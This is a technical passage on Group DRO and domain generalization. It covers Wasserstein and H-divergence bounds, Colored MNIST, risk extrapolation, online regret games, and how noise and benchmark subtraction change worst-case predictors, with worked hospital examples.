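The bound in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, multiplied by the maximum change in loss per unit of movement. In the earlier example, two hospitals have one normally distributed input, centred at 0 and at 4, and the target is centred at 2. The total variation distance from the target to the nearest mixture is about 0.57. The Wasserstein distance to the even mixture is about 1.22, so if the outcome rule is the same everywhere and the expected loss changes by at most 0.1 per unit of input, the target's loss is at most about $V + 0.12$. This bound doesn't work for the error rate, because the error on a single input can jump from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

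A fourth option is the *H-divergence*, which measures how well classifiers from a chosen class can tell two domains apart. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) proves that the H-divergence between two mixtures is never larger than the largest H-divergence between two sources. An encoder that makes the sources indistinguishable therefore makes all their mixtures indistinguishable. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that, for a target outside the hull, the resulting bound grows with both the largest H-divergence between sources and the target's distance from the hull.

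### When the shortcut reverses

Colored MNIST, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019, is a small test of what happens when the target lies outside the set of source mixtures. A classifier sees handwritten digits coloured red or green and has to predict a binary label. In every domain, the label correctly indicates whether the digit is 5 or more in 75% of images. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time at source 1, 80% at source 2 and 10% at the target.

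| Rule | Error at source 1 | Error at source 2 | Error at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Follow the shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Reverse the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

With the error rate as the loss, Group DRO selects the rule that predicts the label from the colour alone. No rule, even one that uses both features, has an error rate below 20% at source 2, because when colour and shape disagree there, the colour is right more often (in the ratio 4 to 3). So $V=0.2$. The guarantee holds for every mixture of the sources, since the colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time and the rule therefore errs at most 20% of the time. At the target the rule errs 90% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

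The domains differ only in how often colour and label agree, so the distance between any two is the difference in that frequency. The nearest mixture to the target is source 2, at a distance of $0.8-0.1=0.7$. The bound is therefore $0.2+0.7=0.9$, which equals the actual error. The density-ratio bound is also $4.5\times0.2=0.9$, because colour disagrees with the label 4.5 times as often in the target as in source 2. Neither bound can be improved without further assumptions.

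The target is still a weighted combination of the sources, but with weights of $-7$ and 8:

$$-7\times0.9+8\times0.8=0.1.$$

Risk is linear in the distribution, so the same weights give the colour rule's error at the target, $-7\times0.1+8\times0.2=0.9$. The target lies on the line through the two sources, beyond source 2 by seven times the distance between the sources.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on this task in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Group DRO reached 22.3% accuracy on the target and ERM 17.1%, compared with 73.0% for a network given only greyscale images. A rule using only colour would get 10%, so the Group DRO and ERM networks must have used shape a little.

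*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a second example, with three classifiers and two sources. The first classifier has error rates of 1% and 4% at the sources, the second has 20% at both, and the third has 3% and 5%. Of the three, Group DRO would choose the first, whose worst error is one percentage point below the third's. At the target, their error rates are 49%, 20% and 4%. The second classifier is the most stable because it uses only the direct causes of the outcome, but the third does much better at the target by using an effect of the outcome whose mechanism happens not to change.

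### Extrapolating the risks

Since the target in Colored MNIST has a negative weight on source 1, one remedy is to let the adversary use negative weights. Krueger and colleagues call this *risk extrapolation*. The weights $\lambda_l$ must still sum to one, but each may go down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}\le0$. The adversary gives every source except the worst one this minimum weight and puts the remainder on the worst, so

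$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l R_l(f)=(1-L\lambda_{\min})\max_l R_l(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{l=1}^{L}R_l(f).$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives Group DRO. With two sources and $\lambda_{\min}=-c$, the objective is the higher risk plus $c$ times the difference between the two risks. In Colored MNIST that is $0.2+0.1c$ for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the shape rule has the lower objective when $c$ exceeds 0.5. For this to happen, the adversary's set only has to include a distribution on which colour is less reliable than shape, not the actual target. At $c=0.5$ the set extends to a distribution on which they are equally reliable.

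By the same linear argument as before, the value of this objective bounds the risk on every genuine distribution in the larger set, but some members of the set aren't distributions. At $c=7$ the set just reaches the target in one direction, while in the other it includes weights of 8 and $-7$, under which the colour would agree with the label 160% of the time. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge these negative probabilities and ask what effect they have on the solution. The set also extends only along differences that already exist among the sources, so negative weights on these two sources would not represent a target with unfamiliar handwriting.

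In practice they prefer to add a penalty, $\beta$ times the variance of the source risks, to the sum of the risks, because they found it simpler and more stable. The penalised network classified 68.7% of the target examples correctly, and the network trained with negative weights classified 66.1% correctly. However, the method is sensitive to when in training the penalty is strengthened, and the paper marks some results on this task as tuned on the test data. On four standard benchmarks without such tuning, the variance penalty's accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below ERM's to 0.5 points above it.

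Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, a predictor with exactly equal squared error across enough domains must use the true causal coefficients. The theorem assumes that each domain comes from an intervention on an input, that each input has three different interventions, and that the inputs include all the causes of the outcome. It does not cover a network trained on finite data with a penalty for unequal risks.

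### Noisier domains

Risk extrapolation treats unavoidable noise as a failure of the model. If the model ignores the charts at the two hospitals with return rates of 4% and 12%, then with $c=1$ the set includes a hospital with a return rate of $2\times12\%-4\%=20\%$, and the method predicts 20% for everyone. By $c=4.75$ the prediction has risen to 50%, from which a doctor would learn nothing. This is the only prediction with equal log loss at both hospitals, but that loss is 0.69, compared with 0.21 at the first hospital and 0.37 at the second under Group DRO.

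Krueger and colleagues work out a case where the penalty selects the wrong input altogether. A cause $X_1$ affects the outcome $Y$ with strength $w$, and $Y$ affects a third variable $X_2$ with strength $v$. Each variable also has independent noise, with variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The squared error of the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$\big(a+w(bv-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2+(bv-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

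If only $\sigma_2$ differs between sources, the risks can be equal only when $b=0$. Minimising the error then gives $a=w$, so the predictor uses only the cause, as intended. Colored MNIST resembles this case, with colour as the effect. If only $\sigma_Y$ differs, equal risks require $bv=1$. Minimising the error then gives $a=0$, so the predictor predicts the outcome from its effect alone.

Their simulations support this. In one setting where the noise in the outcome varied, the average squared error in the weights on effects was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a method for finding features on which the same predictor is optimal at every source. Subtracting the outcome's variance from each source's risk did not help.

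Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply negative weights to IRM. IRM's usual penalty is the squared gradient of a source's risk with respect to the final layer. They prove that this penalty can be small because the training loss is small, even if the model relies on unstable features. The penalty also isn't linear in the distribution, so they square the gradient for each record before averaging. This makes the penalty linear, which lets them extrapolate it with the formula above. They report better results than earlier variants of IRM in simulations and on image datasets.

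### The worst possible colouring

The standard Colored MNIST test fixes one target, where the colour agrees with the label in 10% of images. Jalaldoust and colleagues study the harder problem of how badly a classifier could do at any target consistent with the source data and a *causal diagram*. The diagram shows which variables directly affect which, and marks those whose mechanisms may change. Here the digit determines the label up to annotation errors, the label influences the colour, and the image depends on the digit and the colour. Only how the colour is chosen may change at the target.

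Their algorithm learns the unchanging parts from the sources, represents the unknown link from label to colour with a small set of free parameters, and adjusts those parameters to maximise the classifier's error. The table lists their results beside the errors that Krueger and colleagues measured at the fixed target. Each group trained its own networks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

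| Classifier | Error at the 10% target, Krueger and colleagues | Worst error over all colourings, Jalaldoust and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.9% | about 95% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 90% |
| IRM | 33.1% | 65% |
| Greyscale images only | 27.0% | 25% |

Group DRO's 90% error matches the calculation above only by coincidence. That calculation was for a pure colour rule at the 10% target, and the worst colouring would make the same rule wrong every time. IRM looks fairly safe at the fixed target, but it also does worse than chance when an adversary picks the colours.

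They then use Group DRO to fix the problem. Their procedure starts with a random classifier, finds the worst target for it, adds data generated from that target to a collection, runs Group DRO on the collection, and repeats. In the first generated dataset, green was almost perfectly correlated with label 1, so the next classifier learned to classify by colour. The worst target for that classifier reversed the correlation. With both datasets in the collection, Group DRO learned to ignore colour, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%, the theoretical optimum.

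The minimax objective was therefore sound, but the two original sources were too alike. If colour almost always agrees with the label in one domain and almost always disagrees in the other, their convex hull contains nearly every level of agreement in between. The comparison with ERM, IRM and ordinary Group DRO is unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because its procedure uses a diagram that identifies colour as the feature to vary. The bound may not hold if the diagram is wrong.

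### A game with many targets

So far the learner has had to commit to one predictor before facing one target. Rosenfeld and colleagues think this is too pessimistic a picture of most applications, where targets arrive one after another and nobody picks them out of malice. In their game, each of $T$ rounds has three steps:

1. The learner chooses a predictor $f_t$.
2. The adversary chooses a mixture $q_t$ of the sources.
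3. The learner incurs the risk of $f_t$ on that mixture, and can use the mixture to choose later predictors.

The learner's aim is to keep its *cumulative regret* low:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{q_t}(f_t)-\min_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{q_t}(f).$$

The second term is the total risk of the best single predictor in hindsight. Suppose the risks are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that no predictor is optimal at every source. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the adversary can then force regret of order $\log T$ on any learner. A learner can match this rate by playing, in each round, the predictor with the lowest total risk on all the mixtures so far. This strategy is ERM on the targets already seen, so ERM is minimax-optimal for regret, up to a constant factor.

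This is compatible with the result that Group DRO is minimax-optimal, because the two results concern different objectives. In the earlier example with a single input, the probability of class 1 is 0.9 at source 1 and 0.2 at source 2. The Group DRO rule always predicts 0.5. The table gives the long-run log loss per round.

| Targets | Group DRO | ERM on past targets |
|---|---|---|
| Always source 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
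| Always source 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Alternating between them | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| First round of source 2 after many of source 1 | 0.69 | 1.86 |

Over a long run, ERM does at least as well as Group DRO in the first three rows because it adapts. In the last row its loss is almost three times the Group DRO ceiling, but that round barely affects its regret because the best predictor in hindsight has also adapted to source 1 and does almost as badly. After 100 rounds of source 1, a round of source 2 adds about 0.03 to ERM's regret. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove in general that one more round after $t$ rounds adds regret of order $1/t$, but this does not bound the risk in that round.

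Low regret is the better goal for a hospital network that retrains its model as each new unit reports its outcomes and can tolerate an occasional bad month. It gives no assurance to someone who must install a model once and may harm patients before any outcomes come back. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their game as a supplement to the single-round setting, which they consider suitable for safety-critical uses.

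The adversary can also be allowed slightly negative weights, as in risk extrapolation. The game then becomes much harder, because subtracting one convex risk from another can leave a function that isn't convex. If the adversary sees each predictor before choosing, no deterministic strategy can guarantee that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, the learner can shrink its average regret to zero, but doing so is NP-hard. This is because a fast strategy could be used to approximate the largest set of mutually unconnected points in any network, a problem known to be intractable.

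If a routine can solve these non-convex problems, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy variant of ERM reaches that rate by adding a random linear term to the total risk before minimising it. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, $\log T$ is about 9 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, so the average regret per round is about 0.001 with ordinary mixtures and 0.01 with negative weights.

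## When is Group DRO too cautious for a target domain it never sees?

People who call Group DRO conservative may mean that its guarantee is loose, with $V$ far above the risk that the rule actually has on the target. Or they may mean that the rule itself is cautious, so that some other predictor would have done much better there. Write $m(Q)$ for the lowest risk that any predictor in the class can reach on the target $Q$. The two quantities are

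$$\text{looseness}=V-R_Q(f^*),\qquad \text{caution}=R_Q(f^*)-m(Q).$$

Caution is the regret of $f^*$ on $Q$, and it measures how much accuracy the target's patients lose. Looseness does not harm them directly, but it could lead a hospital to reject a good model because the guaranteed figure looks too high.

### Loose guarantees and cautious rules

Either quantity can be large while the other is zero. The two examples below each use a pair of hospitals, with squared error as the loss and hospital 1 as the target.

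In the first pair, charts relate to outcomes in the same way at both hospitals. Patients with one kind of chart never return to intensive care, and half of those with the other kind do. The second kind makes up 10% of patients at hospital 1 and 80% at hospital 2. In the second pair, all patients have identical charts, but everyone at hospital 1 returns and nobody at hospital 2 does, so Group DRO predicts a 1/2 probability of return for every patient.

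| Pair | $V$ | Risk of $f^*$ | Lowest attainable | Looseness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome rule | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Opposite outcomes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first pair, the rule is the best possible for hospital 1, but the guarantee is eight times the actual risk. In the second pair, the guarantee is exact, but the rule is useless.

Looseness and caution always add up to $V-m(Q)$. If the target is a mixture of the sources, its looseness can't be negative, so its caution is at most $V-m(Q)$. If the loss is also never negative, caution is at most $V$. For example, when the minimax value $V$ is 0.02, caution can't exceed 0.02 on any mixture. Group DRO can therefore be very cautious on a mixture only if its worst-case risk is high.

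### An easy target and a hard source

For a target with mixture weights $q$, looseness is a weighted average over the sources:

$$V-R_Q(f^*)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}q_l\,\big(V-R_l(f^*)\big).$$

Sources that tie for the highest risk contribute nothing to this sum. The guarantee gets looser as the target puts more weight on sources with lower risk.

In the earlier example with return rates of 4% and 12%, hospital 2 alone determines the rule, which predicts 12% for everyone. The table gives the log loss for three targets.

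| Weight on hospital 1 | True return rate | Looseness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 8% | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 4% | 0.159 | 0.040 |

Looseness is proportional to the weight on the easy hospital. Caution rises slowly at first and then faster, increasing almost fivefold as the weight doubles from 50% to 100%. A target only slightly easier than the hard source therefore loses very little.

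Even a caution of 0.04 can change decisions. If a ward kept every patient with a predicted risk above 10% for another day, it would keep all of hospital 1's patients, although their true risk is 4%.

Guo and colleagues describe a similar situation in conditional Group DRO, where one source can receive a dominating weight if the outcome rules differ sharply but in only a few respects. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* reports an extreme case from training language models. A small model learned from three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions, and the loss was its divergence from the relevant expert. The typical size of this divergence varies between experts. When the raw values were used, Group DRO eventually allocated the whole training budget to code, and instruction following, which had slipped furthest from its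 own best level, got almost none. The experiment concerned the division of a training budget and did not measure risk on a new target, but in both cases the source with the largest loss determines the weights, whether or not more training on that source would help.

### Adding a bad source

Adding a source can never lower $V$. For any predictor, the highest risk over $L+1$ sources is at least the highest over the first $L$, and this remains true after minimising over predictors:

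$$V_{L+1}=\min_f\max_{l\le L+1}R_l(f)\ \ge\ \min_f\max_{l\le L}R_l(f)=V_L.$$

The two are equal if the old rule's risk at the new source is at most $V_L$, because the old rule then still solves the problem. But $V$ is at least as large as the lowest risk attainable at each source, so a single source that no rule can predict well keeps $V$ high.

Suppose a faulty export replaces one hospital's outcomes with coin flips. Under log loss, the lowest possible risk there is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and only predicting 1/2 achieves it. That prediction also has a loss of $\log 2$ at every other hospital, so $V = \log 2$ and the rule must predict 1/2 for every chart that occurs at the faulty hospital. This holds even if charts predict the outcome perfectly at all the other hospitals, and however few records the faulty one supplied.

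Zhang and colleagues give an example with squared error, 16 sources and no inputs. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 at the first source and with probabilities 0.86, 0.87 and so on up to 1 at the other fifteen. The table compares the rule with and without the first source, and also includes ERM with equal weights.

| Method | Prediction | Risk at the 0.5 source | Average risk at the other fifteen |
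|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on the fifteen | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.070 |
| Group DRO on all sixteen | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| ERM on all sixteen | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.066 |

Including the sixteenth source raises $V$ from 0.12 to 0.25. For a target that is an even mixture of the other fifteen, caution rises from 0.005 to 0.185. ERM barely changes, because the sixteenth source has only one sixteenth of the weight. Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average of the five highest risks instead of the single highest, which gives a prediction of 0.8. Compared with Group DRO, this prediction lowers the average risk at the other fifteen sources by 0.168 and raises the risk at the sixteenth by 0.09.

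*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) also warns that a few outlier groups can make the Group DRO objective trivial. Li and colleagues add that the convex hull contains such sources by design. A method that lets the user leave out a fraction of the sources could exclude these outliers.

Group DRO is more vulnerable to a bad source than to a few bad records, because it averages the losses within each source. A handful of wrong labels among thousands hardly changes that average, but averaging doesn't dilute errors that run throughout a source. Robust training without group labels instead concentrates on the records with the highest losses, where outliers are most common. *DORO* (2021) found that on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, this kind of training was less accurate than ERM, both on average and for the worst of four demographic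 groups, and that its accuracy fluctuated during training.

In practice, it is difficult to tell a corrupted source from a hard one. Coin-flip outcomes may come from a faulty export or from a real population whose charts carry no information about the outcome. Dropping the source is right in the first case, but in the second it removes protection from real patients. In the table, the risk at the odd source is 0.38 when training leaves it out and 0.25 when training includes it.

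### Sources that contradict each other

No source needs to be noisy or corrupt for the rule to become uninformative. Mohri and colleagues' two-class example already had a rule that predicts 1/2, and the same can happen to part of a model. Suppose

$$Y=X_1+\theta_l X_2+\text{noise},$$

where the two inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at both sources, and $\theta$ is $+1$ at source 1 and $-1$ at source 2. A predictor $X_1+bX_2$ has a squared error of $\sigma^2+(\theta_l-b)^2$. The larger of the two errors is smallest at $b=0$, so the rule keeps $X_1$ and throws $X_2$ away.

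This rule has error $\sigma^2+1$ at both sources, so the guarantee is exact. Anyone who knew which source the target resembled could achieve an error of $\sigma^2$, so the caution is 1 at either source. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, the rule's error is eleven times the lowest attainable.

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* presents the same behaviour as an advantage. Its version of the method uses the target's inputs and maximises explained variance, which keeps a component common to all sources and removes one scattered around zero. Removing the scattered component makes sense if its effect in the target could have either sign, but it discards a useful effect if the target is like one of the sources.

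Discarding it is still better than guessing the wrong sign. A model with $b=1$ has no excess error at source 1 but an excess of 4 at source 2. The caution here comes from not knowing which source the target resembles, and more records from the two sources would not reduce it.

### Where the sources agree

A target may contain only inputs on which the sources agree. Suppose the loss is squared error and the input $X$ is 0 or 1 equally often at each of two sources. When $X=0$, the outcome is 0 at both sources, but when $X=1$, it is 0 at source 1 and 1 at source 2. At the target, the input and outcome are always 0.

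If the predictor can be any function of $X$, it predicts 0 at $X=0$. A prediction of $a$ at $X=1$ has a risk of $a^2/2$ at source 1 and $(1-a)^2/2$ at source 2, so the best choice is $a=1/2$, and $V=0.125$. If the model must predict a constant $c$, because it leaves $X$ out, its risks are

$$R_1=c^2,\qquad R_2=\tfrac12c^2+\tfrac12(1-c)^2.$$

The larger of these is smallest at $c=1/2$, where both are 0.25.

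| Predictor | $V$ | Target risk of $f^*$ | Lowest attainable | Looseness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of $X$ | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both rows use the same data and the same target, which has no patients with $X=1$. In the flexible model, the disagreement between source domains affects only the predictions at $X=1$, so the guarantee is loose for the target but its predictions are no worse. The constant model has to predict one number for both inputs, so the same disagreement makes its predictions worse for the target's patients.

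This holds more generally for flexible models under squared error or log loss. As shown earlier, the best prediction for a mixture is a weighted average of the sources' best predictions. If the sources' best predictions are all equal at some input, the mixture's best prediction there is the same whatever the weights, provided that the input occurs in the least favourable mixture. This is not guaranteed for models with few parameters, because their parameters link the predictions at different inputs.

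The target in this example is not a mixture of the sources, because half of the inputs in every mixture equal 1. A shift the other way, toward more inputs equal to 1, would break the guarantee. If a share $s$ of the target's inputs equals 1, the flexible rule's risk is $0.25s$ whatever the outcomes there, which exceeds $V$ when $s$ is above one half.

Conditional Group DRO, which takes the input distribution from the target, would predict 0 and guarantee a risk of 0 in both rows. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, where the target's inputs differed from those of both sources, it had a lower worst-case risk than Group DRO at every mix of training records. The comparison favours conditional Group DRO because the worst case was over the same set of distributions it trains against.

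### When there is no excess caution

If one predictor has the lowest possible risk at every source, no other predictor can have a lower maximum risk, so it solves Group DRO. It also has the lowest possible risk on every mixture, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the source risks. Its caution is therefore zero for any mixture, as in the first pair of hospitals, though the guarantee can still be very loose.

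This happens when only the inputs differ between sources and the model can represent the outcome rule they share. ERM with enough data then finds the same predictor, so using Group DRO brings no gain or loss. A worse rule can also count as a solution if it errs only on patients who don't affect $V$, such as the children in the earlier example.

Caution is also zero when the target is the least favourable mixture and the game has an equilibrium, because $f^*$ is then a best predictor for that mixture, as shown earlier. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives the same result for minimax decisions in general. Looseness is zero in this case too. Caution and looseness sum to $V-m(Q)$, so both are zero only when $m(Q)=V$, which means that $Q$ is least favourable.

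In the regression with opposite signs, for example, the even mixture is least favourable. Someone who knows only that the target is an even mixture can do no better than ignore $X_2$.

Without an equilibrium the conclusion can fail. In the simplified version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample, the caution on the even mixture is 0.1.

### Is the worst case the right test?

People argued over minimax rules long before Group DRO. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Abraham Wald wrote in 1950 that a minimax solution seemed generally reasonable for someone without a prior distribution over the possibilities. A year later, Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic". He also objected that minimax rules can lead people who have experimental data to act as if they were completely ignorant.

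*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) objects to judging each decision under the worst distribution for that decision, regardless of any evidence about which distributions are plausible. In the regression with opposite signs, suppose we have good reason to think that the target has a 90% chance of resembling source 1 and a 10% chance of resembling source 2. The coefficient on $X_2$ with the lowest expected error is then 0.8.

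| Coefficient on $X_2$ | Excess error if like source 1 | Excess error if like source 2 | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Group DRO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

Group DRO's expected excess is almost three times as large. Whether that is too much depends on how bad an error of 3.24 would be and how much one trusts the 90% figure.

Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish demanding good performance in the worst case from expecting the worst case to happen. When no adversary chooses the target domain, a reasonable method should usually do much better than its worst-case performance. They also criticise the many papers that report results on one deliberately difficult split between training and test domains. They cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that averaged over several splits and found no method better than ERM.

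For safety-critical uses, a worst-case bound can be defended as a requirement even when nobody expects the worst case to occur. Someone certifying a model for any hospital in a region can justify the bound if they believe that good results at nine hospitals don't compensate for dangerous ones at the tenth. Rosenfeld and colleagues accept worst-case rules for such uses, but call them far too conservative elsewhere.

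The worst case over a few sources is also not a very extreme standard. Suppose that hospitals are independent draws from one large population, and that someone fixes a predictor before seeing data from any of them. Ignoring ties, the predictor's risk at a new hospital has a one-in-three chance of exceeding its risk at both of two source hospitals, and a one-in-seventeen chance of exceeding its risk at all of sixteen. These chances are usually higher for $f^*$, because training fits it to its sources. The objection that the worst case is too unlikely to matter is therefore weak with two or three sources, and gets stronger as the number of sources grows.

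### Regret and probability as alternatives

Minimax regret minimises the worst-case caution instead of the worst-case risk. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) favours it for choosing treatments, and calls the criterion based only on the worst outcome "intentionally ultra-conservative". For the hospitals with return rates of 4% and 12%, minimax regret predicts about 7.7% for everyone. The highest caution at either hospital falls from 0.040 under Group DRO to 0.011, while the highest risk rises only from 0.367 to 0.378.

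*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, which lead to the same choice only in special cases. One such case in Group DRO is when every source has the same lowest attainable risk. Regret then subtracts the same number from each source's risk, so the same predictor minimises both the largest risk and the largest regret. The regression with opposite signs is an example, so minimax regret would also discard $X_2$. Minimax regret helps when some sources are harder to predict than others, but not when equally predictable sources disagree.

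Another option is to relax the demand that the rule do well everywhere. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume that source and target domains come from one distribution over domains. They look for the predictor with the smallest $t$ such that

$$\Pr\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ \ge\ \alpha,$$

where $e$ is a randomly drawn domain. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case, and a lower $\alpha$ lets the predictor fail on a share $1-\alpha$ of domains. In the example with sixteen equally likely sources, $\alpha=15/16$ allows one failure. The best choice is to give up the 0.5 source and predict 0.86, exactly as if that source had never been there. The criterion places no limit on the risk at a domain that it gives up.

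Estimating the quantile precisely requires many domains, as Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge, because two hospitals provide almost no information about the worst tenth of hospitals. In practice, they fit a smooth curve to the source risks, with a tail that extends beyond the highest risk. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, their method therefore favours equal risks across domains, as risk extrapolation does, and can be more cautious than Group DRO.

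Whoever trains the model may also be the wrong person to choose $\alpha$. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) trains for a range of attitudes to risk and lets the operator pick one at deployment. This takes more computation and assumes that operators know how risk-averse they are, but according to the paper they may not know this.

### What caution has cost on new targets

Experiments on unseen targets have given mixed results. Li and colleagues used sales data for five coffee products from a New York retailer. They treated each product in turn as new and decided how much to stock using only sales of the other four. For all five products, optimising over the convex hull cost between 1.5% and 3.8% less than pooling the data. Their own adjustable set reduced the cost by up to another 1% for four products and did slightly worse than the hull for the fifth. It had an advantage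 because they chose its settings for the best overall performance, while the hull has no settings to tune. In this test, the hull's excess caution added little cost, and less than pooling did.

In simulations with 20 sources, the average cost was 13.4 units higher with the hull than with the adjustable set when each source had 30 to 100 records, but only 2.6 units higher when each had 200 to 500. Some of the apparent caution may therefore come from noise in the estimated sources.

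Eastwood and colleagues found the opposite with photographs from wildlife cameras. They trained models to recognise 182 species using images from 243 cameras, then tested them on images from 48 other cameras.

| Method | Average risk | Risk at the median camera | Risk at the worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 4.48 |

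Group DRO's risk was more than double ERM's at the median camera and no lower at the worst one. Caution cannot fully explain this, since a cautious rule should at least lower the worst-case risk. Either the trained network was far from the minimax rule, or some of the new cameras produced data unlike any mixture of the old cameras' data.

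## How do noise and the choice of loss change the worst case?

A model can have a high risk at a hospital because it predicts badly there, or because nobody could predict that hospital's outcomes well. Group DRO compares sources by their total risk, so it does not distinguish the two causes. Under squared error the risk splits into one part for each:

$$R_l(f)=s_l+\mathbb{E}_{P_l}\big[(f_l(X)-f(X))^2\big].$$

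Here $f_l(x)$ is the average outcome at source $l$ for patients with inputs $x$, and $s_l$, the *noise*, is the variance of outcomes around that average. The second term is the mean squared distance between the model and $f_l$. Training can reduce only this distance, but both terms count equally in determining which source is worst.

### Two sources with unequal noise

Suppose two sources have the same input distribution, and let $D=\mathbb{E}[(f_1(X)-f_2(X))^2]$ be the mean squared distance between their regression functions. The best predictor for a mixture with weight $q$ on source 1 is then $qf_1+(1-q)f_2$, and its risks are

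$$R_1=s_1+(1-q)^2D,\qquad R_2=s_2+q^2D.$$

Setting these equal and solving for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac12+\frac{s_1-s_2}{2D}.$$

If this number lies between 0 and 1, the predictor is best for its mixture and has the same risk at both sources, so it passes the earlier check for a minimax rule. If the number is above 1 or below 0, Group DRO puts all the weight on the noisier source.

For example, let the average outcome be 2 at source 1 and 1 at source 2, whatever the inputs, so that $D=1$. If the noise is 1 at source 1 and 0.5 at source 2, the weight on source 1 is 0.75, the prediction is 1.75 and both risks are 1.0625. One posted version of *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* leaves out the 2 in the denominator, which would put all the weight on source 1 and raise the risk at source 2 to 1.5. The paper's formula for any number of sources agrees with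 the derivation above.

The next table keeps the noise at source 2 at 0.5 and varies the noise at source 1.

| Noise at source 1 | Weight on source 1 | Prediction | Risk at source 1 | Risk at source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

Once the noise gap reaches $D$, the rule fits only the noisier source. In the last two rows, the risk at source 2 is three times what it could be.

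The same thing can happen with any number of sources. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that in linear regression, Group DRO copies a source's coefficients if their risk is no higher at any other source. Freni and colleagues extend this result to nonlinear regression. The result also explains why Group DRO predicted 12% for everyone in the earlier example with return rates of 4% and 12%.

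### Subtracting a benchmark

One remedy is to subtract a benchmark $c_l$ from each source's risk before looking for the worst source:

$$\min_f\ \max_l\ \big\{R_l(f)-c_l\big\}.$$

Group DRO has $c_l=0$. *Minimax regret* subtracts the lowest risk that any predictor in the class can reach at source $l$. A third criterion subtracts $\mathbb{E}_{P_l}[Y^2]$, the risk of always predicting zero. Minimising the largest such difference across sources is the same as maximising the lowest *explained variance*, $\mathbb{E}_{P_l}[Y^2]-R_l(f)$. This quantity is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero, so the name fits only when outcomes average zero at each source.

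Both benchmarks contain $s_l$, so subtracting either one removes the noise. Some methods for training language models subtract a reference model's loss for a similar reason.

In the example with average outcomes of 2 and 1 and noise of 1 and 0.5, the three criteria give three different predictions.

| Criterion | Prediction | Highest risk | Highest regret | Lowest explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
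| Group DRO | 1.75 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Minimax regret | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Explained variance | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each rule does best in its own column. The explained-variance rule copies source 2 completely because source 2's average outcome is closer to zero, not because of noise.

When all sources share the same input distribution, each criterion yields a weighted average of the source functions, $f_q=\sum_l q_lf_l$, and the criteria differ only in how the adversary chooses the weights. Under minimax regret, the adversary maximises the disagreement between sources, $\sum_l q_l\,\mathbb{E}[(f_l(X)-f_q(X))^2]$. Group DRO adds the average noise to this objective. Under explained variance, the adversary minimises $\mathbb{E}[f_q(X)^2]$.

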